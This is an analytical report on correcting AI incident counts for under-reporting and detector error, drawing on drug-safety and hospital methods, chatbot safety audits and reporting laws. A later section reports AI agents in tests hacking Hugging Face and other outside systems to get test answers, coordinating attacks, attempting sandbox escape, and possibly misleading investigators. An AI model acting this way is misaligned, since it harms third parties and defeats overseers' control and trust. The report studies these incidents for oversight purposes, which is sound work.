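Some patients may have reacted to the new ingredients or absorbed the drug differently, but no plausible change in the tablets could have made side effects 2,000 times as common. Dividing by a measure of public attention would have corrected the count only if attention to Eltroxin had also grown 2,000-fold.

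Reports can also fall while a drug stays equally risky. In the 1980s J.C.P. Weber found that British reports on a group of anti-inflammatory drugs climbed until about the second year after launch and then declined, though doctors kept prescribing them. Presumably doctors no longer thought the side effects were worth reporting. More recent American data show this pattern for few drugs, so regulators can't simply apply a standard correction for a drug's age. A similar decline in reports about AI agents would look like an improvement in safety.

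Drug regulators mostly respond by not treating report counts as rates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns users of its public database that the reports can't show how often a side effect occurs. British regulators mark newer drugs with a black triangle and ask doctors to report every suspected reaction to them. For established drugs, they ask mainly for serious reactions. This deliberately makes reporting uneven, but the regulators know when the rules change.

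Drug regulators also compare proportions of reports. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 reports about a drug mention liver damage, or 3 percent, compared with 1 percent of reports about all other drugs. The ratio is 3. British regulators have used a ratio of at least 2, along with a minimum number of cases and a statistical test, as a reason to investigate. If publicity doubles every kind of report about the drug, the ratio stays at 3. But if newspapers write specifically about liver damage and only those reports double, 60 of 1,030 reports mention it and the ratio rises to 5.8. The comparison of incidents with related posts on X has the same weakness, because it removes the effect of publicity only if publicity affects both counts equally.

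A high ratio is therefore a reason to look further, and regulators then check records that don't depend on anyone deciding to report. The FDA's Sentinel system searches the insurance claims and health records of many millions of patients, including those who took a drug and had no side effects.

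## Classified incidents and sampled conversations: correcting for what detectors miss

Chatbot companies often have logs of conversations, including those in which nothing went wrong, that resemble the health records the FDA searches. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so companies use software to flag the suspicious ones. The software misses some harmful conversations and flags some harmless ones. Medical tests produce the same two kinds of error, and epidemiologists use a short formula to correct for them.

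### Correcting for a test's mistakes

A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 20 percent and a specificity of 95 percent checks 9,000 conversations, of which 3,000 contain a failure. It correctly flags 600 conversations and wrongly flags 300 of the 6,000 without a failure. The 900 flagged conversations are 10 percent of the total, while the true share with failures is 33 percent.

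The flagged share is the apparent prevalence. In general:

apparent prevalence = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the rearranged version in 1978:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, this gives (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.15, or 33 percent. If the specificity were perfect, every flag would be correct and the estimate would be 0.10 / 0.20, or 50 percent. If it were 90 percent, the estimate would be zero, because false alarms would explain all the flags.

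A weak detector also magnifies errors. Dividing by 0.15 turns an error of one percentage point in the apparent prevalence into an error of almost seven points in the corrected estimate. The formula also assumes that the detector makes mistakes as often on new conversations as it did on the ones used to measure its accuracy. That won't hold if, say, those conversations contained blatant failures and the failures in the new ones are subtle.

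When the harm is rare, specificity matters most. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations include 100 harmful ones. A detector with 99 percent specificity will flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so even if it catches all 100 harmful ones, about 99 percent of its flags are wrong.

### An AI judge that flagged nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) applied this correction to an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model (the AI judge) scored each conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether the conversation counted as a failure. The conversations came from a program that generated test orders, with extra weight on difficult ones, so they don't represent conversations with ordinary customers.

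To measure sensitivity, human reviewers read the full transcripts and listed recurring problems. In one batch they found nine, of which the automated system had caught two (22 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 55). In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the gate flagged none of the conversations.

The paper attributes both results to the gate. But judging by their numbering, the 100 conversations include the ones with the nine patterns, and the gate flagged none of the 100. The two catches presumably came from a separate log of the judge's low scores, so the 22 percent applies to that detector rather than the gate.

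Much of the trouble arose after detection. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described problems with the cart or with confirming the order. The scoring form had no category for such problems, so 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't answer or broke a fixed rule. This is closer to under-reporting than to under-ascertainment. Connecting the notes to the gate might be enough to fix it, but someone would first have to check how many of the 125 notes were false alarms.

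Zhang and colleagues calculate that an apparent failure rate of 10 percent corresponds to a true rate between 29 and 56 percent, using sensitivities of 18 to 22 percent and specificities of 95 to 100 percent. They present this only as an illustration because they never measured the specificity. They also apply a sensitivity measured over patterns to a failure rate measured over conversations. If a problem recurs in 50 conversations and the detector catches it in one, the pattern counts as detected, even though the detector caught only 2 percent of the affected conversations.

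The correction is useless when the gate flags nothing. With a sensitivity of 20 percent and perfect specificity, it estimates a true rate of zero, despite the 23 known defects. With the same sensitivity and a specificity of 95 percent, it estimates minus 33 percent. If the gate has perfect specificity but can't detect these defects at all, its sensitivity is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

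A detector that flags nothing still provides information if it has a proven record of catching problems, which the coffee agent's gate did not have. For example, if a judge that catches 80 percent of bad conversations flags none in a sample of 100, the true rate of bad conversations is probably below 4 percent.

Human reviewers also miss defects. Two people independently labelled 80 of the conversations. One flagged 15 and the other 9, including 8 that both flagged. All but one of the disagreements were real defects that one reviewer had overlooked. Comparing a judge with a single reviewer therefore measures how many of that reviewer's flagged defects the judge catches, but the reviewer may have missed many others.

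### Sorting security records into 20 risks

Researchers also use language models to sort incidents already on record. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranks the ten most important risks for applications built on language models, mainly by expert vote. Lambros and Wilson (2026), who both help lead the OWASP project, compared that vote with public records in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*.

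The study collected 7,714 records and labelled 6,639 of them. Of the labelled records, 6,297 came from three databases of software vulnerabilities, which list flaws whether or not they have harmed anyone, and 342 came from AIAAIC. Three language models voted on which of 20 risk categories, if any, each record belonged to.

For this kind of sorting, the correction is easier to write with precision, the share of a category's labelled records that really belong there, and recall, which is another name for sensitivity:

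true count = labelled count × precision / recall

If the models put 100 records in a category with 50 percent precision and 25 percent recall, 50 of the labels are correct, and those 50 are a quarter of the 200 records that belong in the category.

Precision ranged from 93 percent for prompt injection, in which hostile text makes a model disobey its instructions, to 13 percent for weaknesses in the numerical indexes that some AI systems use to search text. Low precision always lowers the estimate and only low recall raises it, so one passage in the paper is wrong when it says that categories with low precision get large upward corrections.

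Lambros and Wilson put these corrections into a negative binomial model that infers each category's latent incidence, the underlying rate of incidents once sorting errors are removed. But the 323 spot checks of precision all used records from the vulnerability databases, so for AIAAIC the model assigns equal probability to every precision from 0 to 100 percent. Nobody had measured recall on AIAAIC's records for 16 of the 20 categories either, so the model uses a Beta(1, 101) prior for those.

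An analyst who started with every value of recall equally likely, then watched the models miss 100 true cases out of 100, would end up with exactly this prior. Its mean is 1/102, or about 1 percent. Since the correction divides by recall, written r, the average correction factor under the prior is:

∫ 101 (1 − r)^100 / r dr, from 0 to 1

For very small r, the expression inside the integral is close to 101 / r, so each successively smaller tenfold range of r adds about 230 to the integral. The average correction factor is therefore infinite, as it was with the vague prior on reporting in the section on tuberculosis. A Beta(2, 202) prior has the same mean recall but an average correction factor of 203. The two priors differ mainly in how much weight they give to recall very close to zero, where there are no data.

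The infinite average doesn't directly distort the results here, because Lambros and Wilson summarise each category by its median rank and a 90 percent interval, and a rank can't go above 20. But the prior does make those intervals wide. Its median correction factor is about 146, with 90 percent of the probability between 34 and roughly 2,000. If the model draws recall separately for each category, two categories with the same number of AIAAIC records could easily have estimated totals that differ by a factor of ten.

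The prior also fits badly with the size of the source. At a recall of 1 percent, four correctly labelled AIAAIC records would imply 400 records in that category, but the source supplied only 342 across all categories. The 1 percent might make sense if it also covered incidents that never reached AIAAIC, but hand-labelling the records in a database can't show how many incidents are missing from it.

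| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank from incidents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 4 to 18 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 | 16 | 6 to 20 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| Weaponised abuse | 17 | 8 | 3 to 15 |

Few of the risks have a firm rank. Disclosure of sensitive information ranks between about 1 and 6 on the incident data and is also near the top of the experts' list, while three of the narrower risks are near the bottom of both. Misinformation also has a narrow interval, but its high rank comes largely from AIAAIC, where nobody checked the precision. Many of its records are deepfake stories that would fit equally well under weaponised abuse, and the interval doesn't allow for that. The two rankings agree only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 (90 percent interval −0.16 to 0.57).

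The analysis ends with a blended ranking that gives the vote three-quarters of the weight. Prompt injection is almost certain to be in the top three because of the vote.

The researchers also tested four language models individually, and none gave a ranking clearly closer to the one from 1,200 hand-labelled records. This is only weak evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter, because three of the four had already voted in the original sorting. One person did all the hand-labelling and overruled the models' consensus on 553 of the 1,200 records, so a different person might have produced different labels.

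### 20,000 conversations with a mental-health chatbot

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) sampled real conversations with Ash, a chatbot designed for mental-health support, whereas the coffee study used artificial conversations and the OWASP study used only published records. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

The researchers drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They looked for conversations in which a user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm but received no crisis resources, such as a hotline number.

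Ash already has a safety classifier that monitors users' messages and displays a banner with crisis resources. For the study, a separate AI judge read every conversation four times. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the safety classifier hadn't.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge's readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
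| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of those, caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as showing risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

Flags fell by 61 percent from September to December, mostly because the threshold changed. The September rule had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with. Under the December rule, September would have had 258 flags, and the drop would have been 13 percent. A reader who saw only the totals might think users had become much less distressed.

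All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, Ash had the user promise to contact another person but didn't give a hotline number until two conversations later.

The paper's headline failure rate is 3 out of 800 flagged conversations, or 0.38 percent. But clinicians judged 264 of these to be false alarms and never read the 456 that the safety classifier had caught. Ash failed in 3 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, or almost 4 percent. Both rates cover only conversations that the judge flagged.

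To look for cases the judge had missed, clinicians read another 600 conversations, chosen at random from the 20,000, without seeing the automated results. They found six that showed risk. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. The judge had also flagged five of the other 594, which makes its specificity 99.2 percent.

Even if 600 sampled conversations contain no failures, other conversations may contain some. If 0.5 percent of all conversations contained failures, the chance of seeing none in 600 would be about 5 percent (0.995⁶⁰⁰). Stamatis and colleagues therefore give 0.5 percent as the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

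This limit is a share of all conversations, and only about 1 percent of conversations showed any risk, so Ash could fail in half of the risky ones and still stay within it. Six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 46 percent among people at risk.

The paper also divides the three known failures by the judge's sensitivity (95 percent interval: 54 to 100 percent) and estimates 3 to 5.5 failures in all 20,000 conversations. This assumes that the judge is as good at flagging conversations that Ash mishandled as those it handled well, but all six conversations used to measure the sensitivity were handled well. If one language model misses veiled language, another may well miss it too, and then the true number would be higher. The errors don't always coincide, though. One user described self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours, which the safety classifier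 missed in later messages, and Ash still responded with crisis resources.

The judge flagged 2.24 percent of conversations in December. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the measured sensitivity and specificity gives an estimated true share at risk of 1.4 percent. But a small error in specificity changes this estimate a lot. The 95 percent interval for specificity runs from 98.1 to 99.7 percent, and across that range the corrected share rises from 0.35 to 1.95 percent.

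### A million users and a dozen entries

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people may be in both groups. With more than 800 million weekly users, these percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

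These shares are so small that tiny measurement errors could change them a lot, as OpenAI itself warns. It publishes neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its method, and doesn't say whether the estimates already correct for errors. If 0.15 percent were simply the share of users flagged, the true share would be:

| Specificity | If sensitivity is 50% | If sensitivity is 90% |
|---|---|---|
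| 100% | 0.30% | 0.17% |
| 99.95% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 99.9% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 99.85% | 0 | 0 |

Ash's judge would raise far too many false alarms for this job. Its specificity is 99.2 percent, so false alarms alone would come to 0.8 percent, five times OpenAI's figure. By the rule of three, even showing that a detector's specificity is above 99.9 percent requires about 3,000 harmless examples with no false alarms.

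Incident databases contain far fewer such cases. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025. They found 77 matches in the OECD's monitor for the same year, but only three individual cases remained after they cleaned the data.

OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million and AIID's 12 entries count different things, so dividing one by the other would give a meaningless correction factor of 100,000. OpenAI's 1.2 million are people who show signs of distress, and many of them would have been suicidal even if they had never used a chatbot. Some may have received good advice from it. In the model from the first section, this figure measures exposure. AIID's entries are about alleged harm, usually after a family or a plaintiff has blamed the chatbot.

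Estimating the number of incidents from the number of distressed users requires knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly to them. OpenAI says an update cut the rate of inadequate responses by an estimated 65 percent, but it does not give the rate itself. The failure rates used in the first section came from deliberately difficult test conversations.

The time periods also differ. If 1.2 million people were in distress each week, the yearly total could range from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to 62 million, if they were different people each week. The databases also count stories as well as people. OpenAI's announcement is a single AIID entry, *Incident 1253*, although it concerns hundreds of thousands of users a week. The OECD's monitor has one entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), for dozens of cases that medical professionals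 had reported.

Outsiders can check a detector's sensitivity by testing it on cases where they already know the right answer. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. ChatGPT is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations, but no alerts arrived.

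OpenAI disputes the test, saying that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account and that most of the tests had probably ended by then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on a Reuters report. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the test, replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

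Even if the testers are right, their result is about parental alerts and may not apply to the weekly estimates. A company may reasonably want stronger evidence before it contacts a parent than before it counts a case in a statistic.

### What a sample of logs can show

Like the infection surveys in England, a random sample of logs can measure how common a type of incident is without relying on anyone to report it. Sampling works best when reviewers also read conversations that the detector didn't flag.

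Suppose a company has a million conversations, and its detector flags 10,000. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged ones and find that 250 are harmful, which implies 5,000 harmful conversations among those flagged. They also read 5,000 of the 990,000 unflagged ones and find one that is harmful. Since each unflagged conversation they read represents 198, the estimate for missed cases is 198 and the total is about 5,200. The estimate for missed cases is imprecise because it rests on a single find, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 5 to 1,100. Reading more flagged conversations wouldn't narrow that interval, so most of the extra effort should go into unflagged ones.

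Without that second step, a sample gives little more than a lower limit. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of about 42,900 sessions from five weeks of AI coding agent use by programmers at Meta. Automatic classifiers flagged 29.2 percent of the sessions for problems such as getting stuck in a loop or ignoring instructions. The researchers required the classifiers to be right about at least 80 percent of their flags, so at least roughly 23 percent of sessions had a problem that the classifiers caught. If the classifiers caught only half of the problem sessions, the true share would be at least roughly 47 percent.

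In 2,833 of these sessions, the classifiers flagged changes that the user hadn't asked for. *Scheming in the wild*, which also covered agents that ignored instructions, found 698 incidents in five months of posts worldwide. Most of the changes at Meta were probably too minor for anyone to post about, but the comparison gives an idea of how many incidents appear only in a company's logs.

But logs stop when the user closes the chat, and much of the harm happens later. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts from people who said that a chatbot had damaged their own mental health or that of someone close to them. Four relatives, partners or friends described a suicide. Others described serious effects on work and relationships, which a company's reviewers could learn about only if the user mentioned them. These accounts can't show how common such harm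 is, because people chose to come forward and nobody verified what they wrote.

Linking logs to later events, such as hospital admissions, would help with this. Researchers would still need to compare users with similar people who didn't use a chatbot, since people who were already unwell may talk to chatbots more.

Relying on consent may also bias the sample. Ash's users had opted in to sharing their conversations, and Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that these users may differ from others in how distressed they are or how much they trust the service. Someone hiding suicidal thoughts from their family may be especially unlikely to let researchers read about them. Non-response caused a similar problem in the English surveys, and weighting the sample by age and hours of use wouldn't correct for differences in distress among people who match on both.

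Some systems have no logs to sample. Anyone can download an open-weight model or a face-swapping program and run it on their own computer, where no company sees what they do with it. If stricter safeguards on a commercial chatbot push some of its riskiest users towards such programs, harmful conversations will become rarer in the company's logs, even if those users come to as much harm as before.

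## What AI developers find in their own records and what they must report

AI companies also log what their agents do in safety tests and internal work. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, some agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test answers. KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its test.

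The victim noticed the incident before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI held the logs. More incidents came out over the next three months, many of them weeks or months after they happened.

### How the incidents came to light

By early August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates leading models, had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic disclosed four other cases between late July and early September, in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists Meta among the companies that made similar disclosures, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

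Many of these cases surfaced because people had started looking. After the Hugging Face hack, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, as Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out. Some were old by then. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to the magazine Information Age. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, Fortune reported, most of them from May or June. (These are not the British institute's 19 actions.)

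Searching old records can badly distort a trend. Suppose a company's agents cause 10 incidents every month from May to September, and staff notice only one each month at the time. At the end of September, the company searches its logs for May and June and finds the other 18. Its records now show a drop from 10 incidents in June to one in July, although the actual number stayed the same.

| | May | June | July | August | September |
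|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Known incidents, by date of discovery | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Known incidents, by date they happened | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The incidents look like a September outbreak when sorted by discovery date, but sorting them by the date they happened makes the agents look ten times safer from July onwards. Deconvolution wouldn't help, because it requires a stable pattern of delays between incident and discovery, and the search suddenly changed that pattern. An analyst would have to know which months the company had searched and how thoroughly.

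The Hugging Face case also suggests a way to measure how well developers monitor their own agents. If outside organisations noticed 20 intrusions and the developer had already spotted 5 of them, its monitoring would have a sensitivity of about 25 percent for intrusions that victims notice. Sensitivity could well be lower for intrusions that are harder to notice.

### 19 cases and tens of thousands of episodes

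In late September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Her sources said the total could grow well beyond that.

Dividing 19 by, say, 20,000 doesn't show that OpenAI publishes one incident in a thousand, because the 19 cases are OpenAI's alone and the larger figure also covers Anthropic. The larger figure also includes tests in which the company was trying to make a model misbehave, as well as attempts that failed. Most of the episodes weren't known to have caused any real-world harm.

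The two numbers are probably also based on different units. About 1,200 agents found the message board that the Hugging Face attackers used to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack. That is one published case, but a reviewer checking logs agent by agent could record it as 700 episodes. In contrast, the OECD's monitor combined breaches by three companies' models into a single entry, *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026).

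The made-up breakdown below shows how much this matters.

| Type of episode | Number |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that testers were trying to provoke | 16,000 |
| Other attempts that failed | 3,300 |
| Successful, but only within the company's own systems | 600 |
| Successful, and reached an outside system | 100 |
| All episodes under review | 20,000 |

If the last 100 episodes belonged to 25 separate incidents, and the company had published 19 of them, its reporting probability would be 76 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Nobody outside the companies knows the real breakdown.

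The total also grows with the amount of testing. Mills's sources said that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. If models misbehaved in 2 percent of 500,000 runs, there would be 10,000 episodes. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox, a closed-off testing environment, in 1.5 percent of test runs. But Anthropic had set tasks that no model could solve without escaping, so the percentage can't be applied to ordinary use.

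There is some disagreement about whose failure these incidents were. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that outside experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments, and that testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards. Fault matters for deciding what to fix, but an agent breaking into a third party's server counts as an incident even if preventable weaknesses made it possible.

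A usable reporting rate would need the same definition of an incident for both of its numbers. The definition could count each time an agent read or changed something on an outside system without the owner's permission, treating all agents working together against the same target as one incident. Each company would then publish the number of runs in which agents could reach the internet, with separate figures for tests, internal work and customer use.

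The company would also have to say how it searched. Suppose agents could reach the internet in a million runs. The company checks 100,000 of these at random and finds 6 incidents, which implies 60 in all. If tests with planted examples show that its search catches 60 percent of incidents, the estimate rises to 100. If the company had published 20 incidents, its reporting probability would be about 20 percent, though with only 6 incidents found, it could plausibly be from 9 to 54 percent.

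### What hospitals found in their charts

Hospitals have long asked staff to report injuries caused by treatment, and researchers have checked those reports against patients' charts. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) examined 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Trained reviewers scanned each chart for "triggers", signs that something may have gone wrong, such as a dose of an antidote or an unplanned return to surgery. When they found one, they read further to see whether the treatment had harmed the patient, and doctors checked their conclusions.

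The chart review found 354 injuries. A method based on the hospitals' billing codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4.

Staff reports therefore picked up about one injury for every 90 in the charts. That ratio doesn't hold even at other hospitals. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared reporting systems with a chart review of Medicare patients and found that the systems had captured about 14 percent of harmful events, which implies a correction factor of about 7. Hospital administrators said that staff often hadn't thought they were supposed to report the missing events.

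Developers' searches resemble chart review, since both look for harm in records kept for another purpose. But a hospital has a chart for every patient, and researchers can choose charts without knowing whether anything went wrong. A developer that has just learned of one break-in will naturally search for others like it, and may miss kinds of misbehaviour nobody has thought of yet. Checking some runs at random would help find them.

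A medical chart records both the treatment and what happened to the patient. An AI agent's log shows the commands the agent sent but often not what they did to someone else's computer, so the developer may need the victim's records as well. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, it can't search them in September for an incident from June.

### What the law requires

Searching their own records for incidents is mostly voluntary for developers, but several governments now require them to report the worst incidents they know about. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computation used in training. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious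 injury.

Four kinds of event count as critical:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

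A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law also covers risks of serious injury to more than 50 people.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares this law with newer ones in New York and Illinois, both of which take effect in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits could improve incident counts more than the shorter deadline if auditors look at incidents the company chose not to report.

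The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. These include death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to report to national authorities, but the EU has postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

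| | California | New York | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Providers of models with "systemic risk" |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million after that | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
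| What the public sees | A yearly summary from 2027 | A yearly report from a state office | No regular publication of incidents |

In California, smaller developers must also report, but only large ones face fines (O'Melveny). Members of the public can submit reports too. Nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request (CalMatters, 2025), and the versions that legislators and the governor receive may omit anything a company calls a trade secret.

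None of this requires a company to search its logs for incidents it doesn't know about. A developer that searches thoroughly will have more to report than one that doesn't search, and may seem more dangerous as a result.

### Below the threshold

California's AI safety law did not require the Hugging Face hack to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The threshold is very high, and the hack caused no known deaths or injuries. Nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.

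No correction factor can account for incidents below a legal reporting threshold, because their probability of being reported is zero unless a company volunteers a report. An analyst can estimate their number only by extrapolating from incidents above the threshold, which requires knowing how quickly incidents become rarer as severity increases.

Suppose every incident costs at least $10,000, and the share of incidents that cost more than x dollars is:

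share above x = (10,000 / x)^α

This is a Pareto distribution, which often fits losses that range from small to enormous. A higher α means that large losses are rarer.

| α | Share above $1 million | Share above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1.2 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 1 million |

With a threshold of $1 million, ten reports would imply between 400 and 2,500 incidents, which is a wide but still informative range. With a threshold of $1 billion, a single report would imply between 10,000 and a million. The most likely number of reports in a given year is zero, which would be compatible with a true total of 30,000 even at the lowest α (by the rule of three). The number of small incidents could also double without anyone noticing.

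High reporting thresholds are useful because a count of AI disasters might be nearly complete, like the police count of fatal crashes. But that count would give little information about agents that nearly caused a disaster.

Voluntary reports complicate the count further. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but Hennis (2026) questions whether the AI Act required it to in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. If companies report more than they have to after a scandal and then return to the minimum, the EU's count will fall even if agents behave no better. Regulators could avoid this confusion by recording which reports were compulsory.

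### What investors hear

Publicly traded American companies also generally have to tell investors about an event if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. That depends on the size of the company as well as the harm, so a small firm might have to disclose a $300 million loss when Alphabet would not.

Chincholikar and Chawla compared 307 AIID incidents with securities filings and found only seven of them there, and three of those appeared only through a legal consequence. For 278 of the other 300, the filings contained only general warnings about the same kind of technology or harm, and just 84 of those warnings matched both. For example, a company might warn that AI could produce biased results without mentioning that its own system had recently produced them.

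The researchers also read in full every relevant filing for 40 incidents that seemed undisclosed, and found no disclosure that their keyword search had missed. So the low figure is probably accurate, at least for incidents that had already made the news.

Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Microsoft and Amazon account for 254 of the incidents, 3 of which led to a specific or legal disclosure. The other 16 companies made such disclosures for 4 of their 53 incidents. That fits a disclosure threshold that rises with company size, but seven disclosures are too few to rule out other explanations or to show whether companies disclose severe incidents more often. Companies disclosed 2 of 42 severe incidents and 4 of 215 limited ones. Even if the true rate were three times as high for severe incidents, there would be only a 23 percent chance of detecting the difference in a sample like this.

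Chincholikar and Chawla stress that a missing disclosure doesn't mean a company broke the law. Securities law exists to inform investors, and most AI incidents don't affect a large company's profits.

### Proposals for wider reporting

In September 2026, GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which makes seven recommendations. Two of them would bring cases like the Hugging Face one into the record by requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Two others would help developers and investigators find incidents by requiring developers to preserve specified data and by making it easier to tell whose agent had done something. OpenAI took days to work that out in July.

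GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious cases, and follow-up to make sure developers fix the problem and share the lessons. It suggests trying "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly.

Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law is too narrow. It covers models based on the resources needed to train them, but an agent's risk also depends on how independently it acts, where people use it and which tools it has. Developers of open-weight models can't see what happens on other people's computers, so Matias and Zhang want companies further along the supply chain to report too. They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. If so, people searching logs shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

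Some companies now favour more reporting. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). An alliance of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, is drafting its own framework, under which members would disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records, according to *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (Axios, 2026). Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies in September to develop new AI safety regulations.

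Part of the case against wider reporting duties is the burden they would place on companies and regulators. In a letter to California a year before the hack, OpenAI (2025) compared AI to the Space Race and asked how the country would have fared if the state had burdened its aerospace companies with rules that slowed innovation. If companies reported 20,000 episodes and each took an official an hour to read, reading them all would take ten people a year, and they might miss the few that mattered.

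Wider reporting duties could also discourage testing. A company that spends months trying to make its models misbehave will have more near misses to report than one that barely tests. If newspapers then rank companies by near misses, the careful company will look worse. Reporting test results separately, along with the number of test runs, would remove much of this problem.

Fines create a similar difficulty because people don't volunteer their errors to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries and found that few systems succeed at both helping people learn from mistakes and punishing those responsible. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

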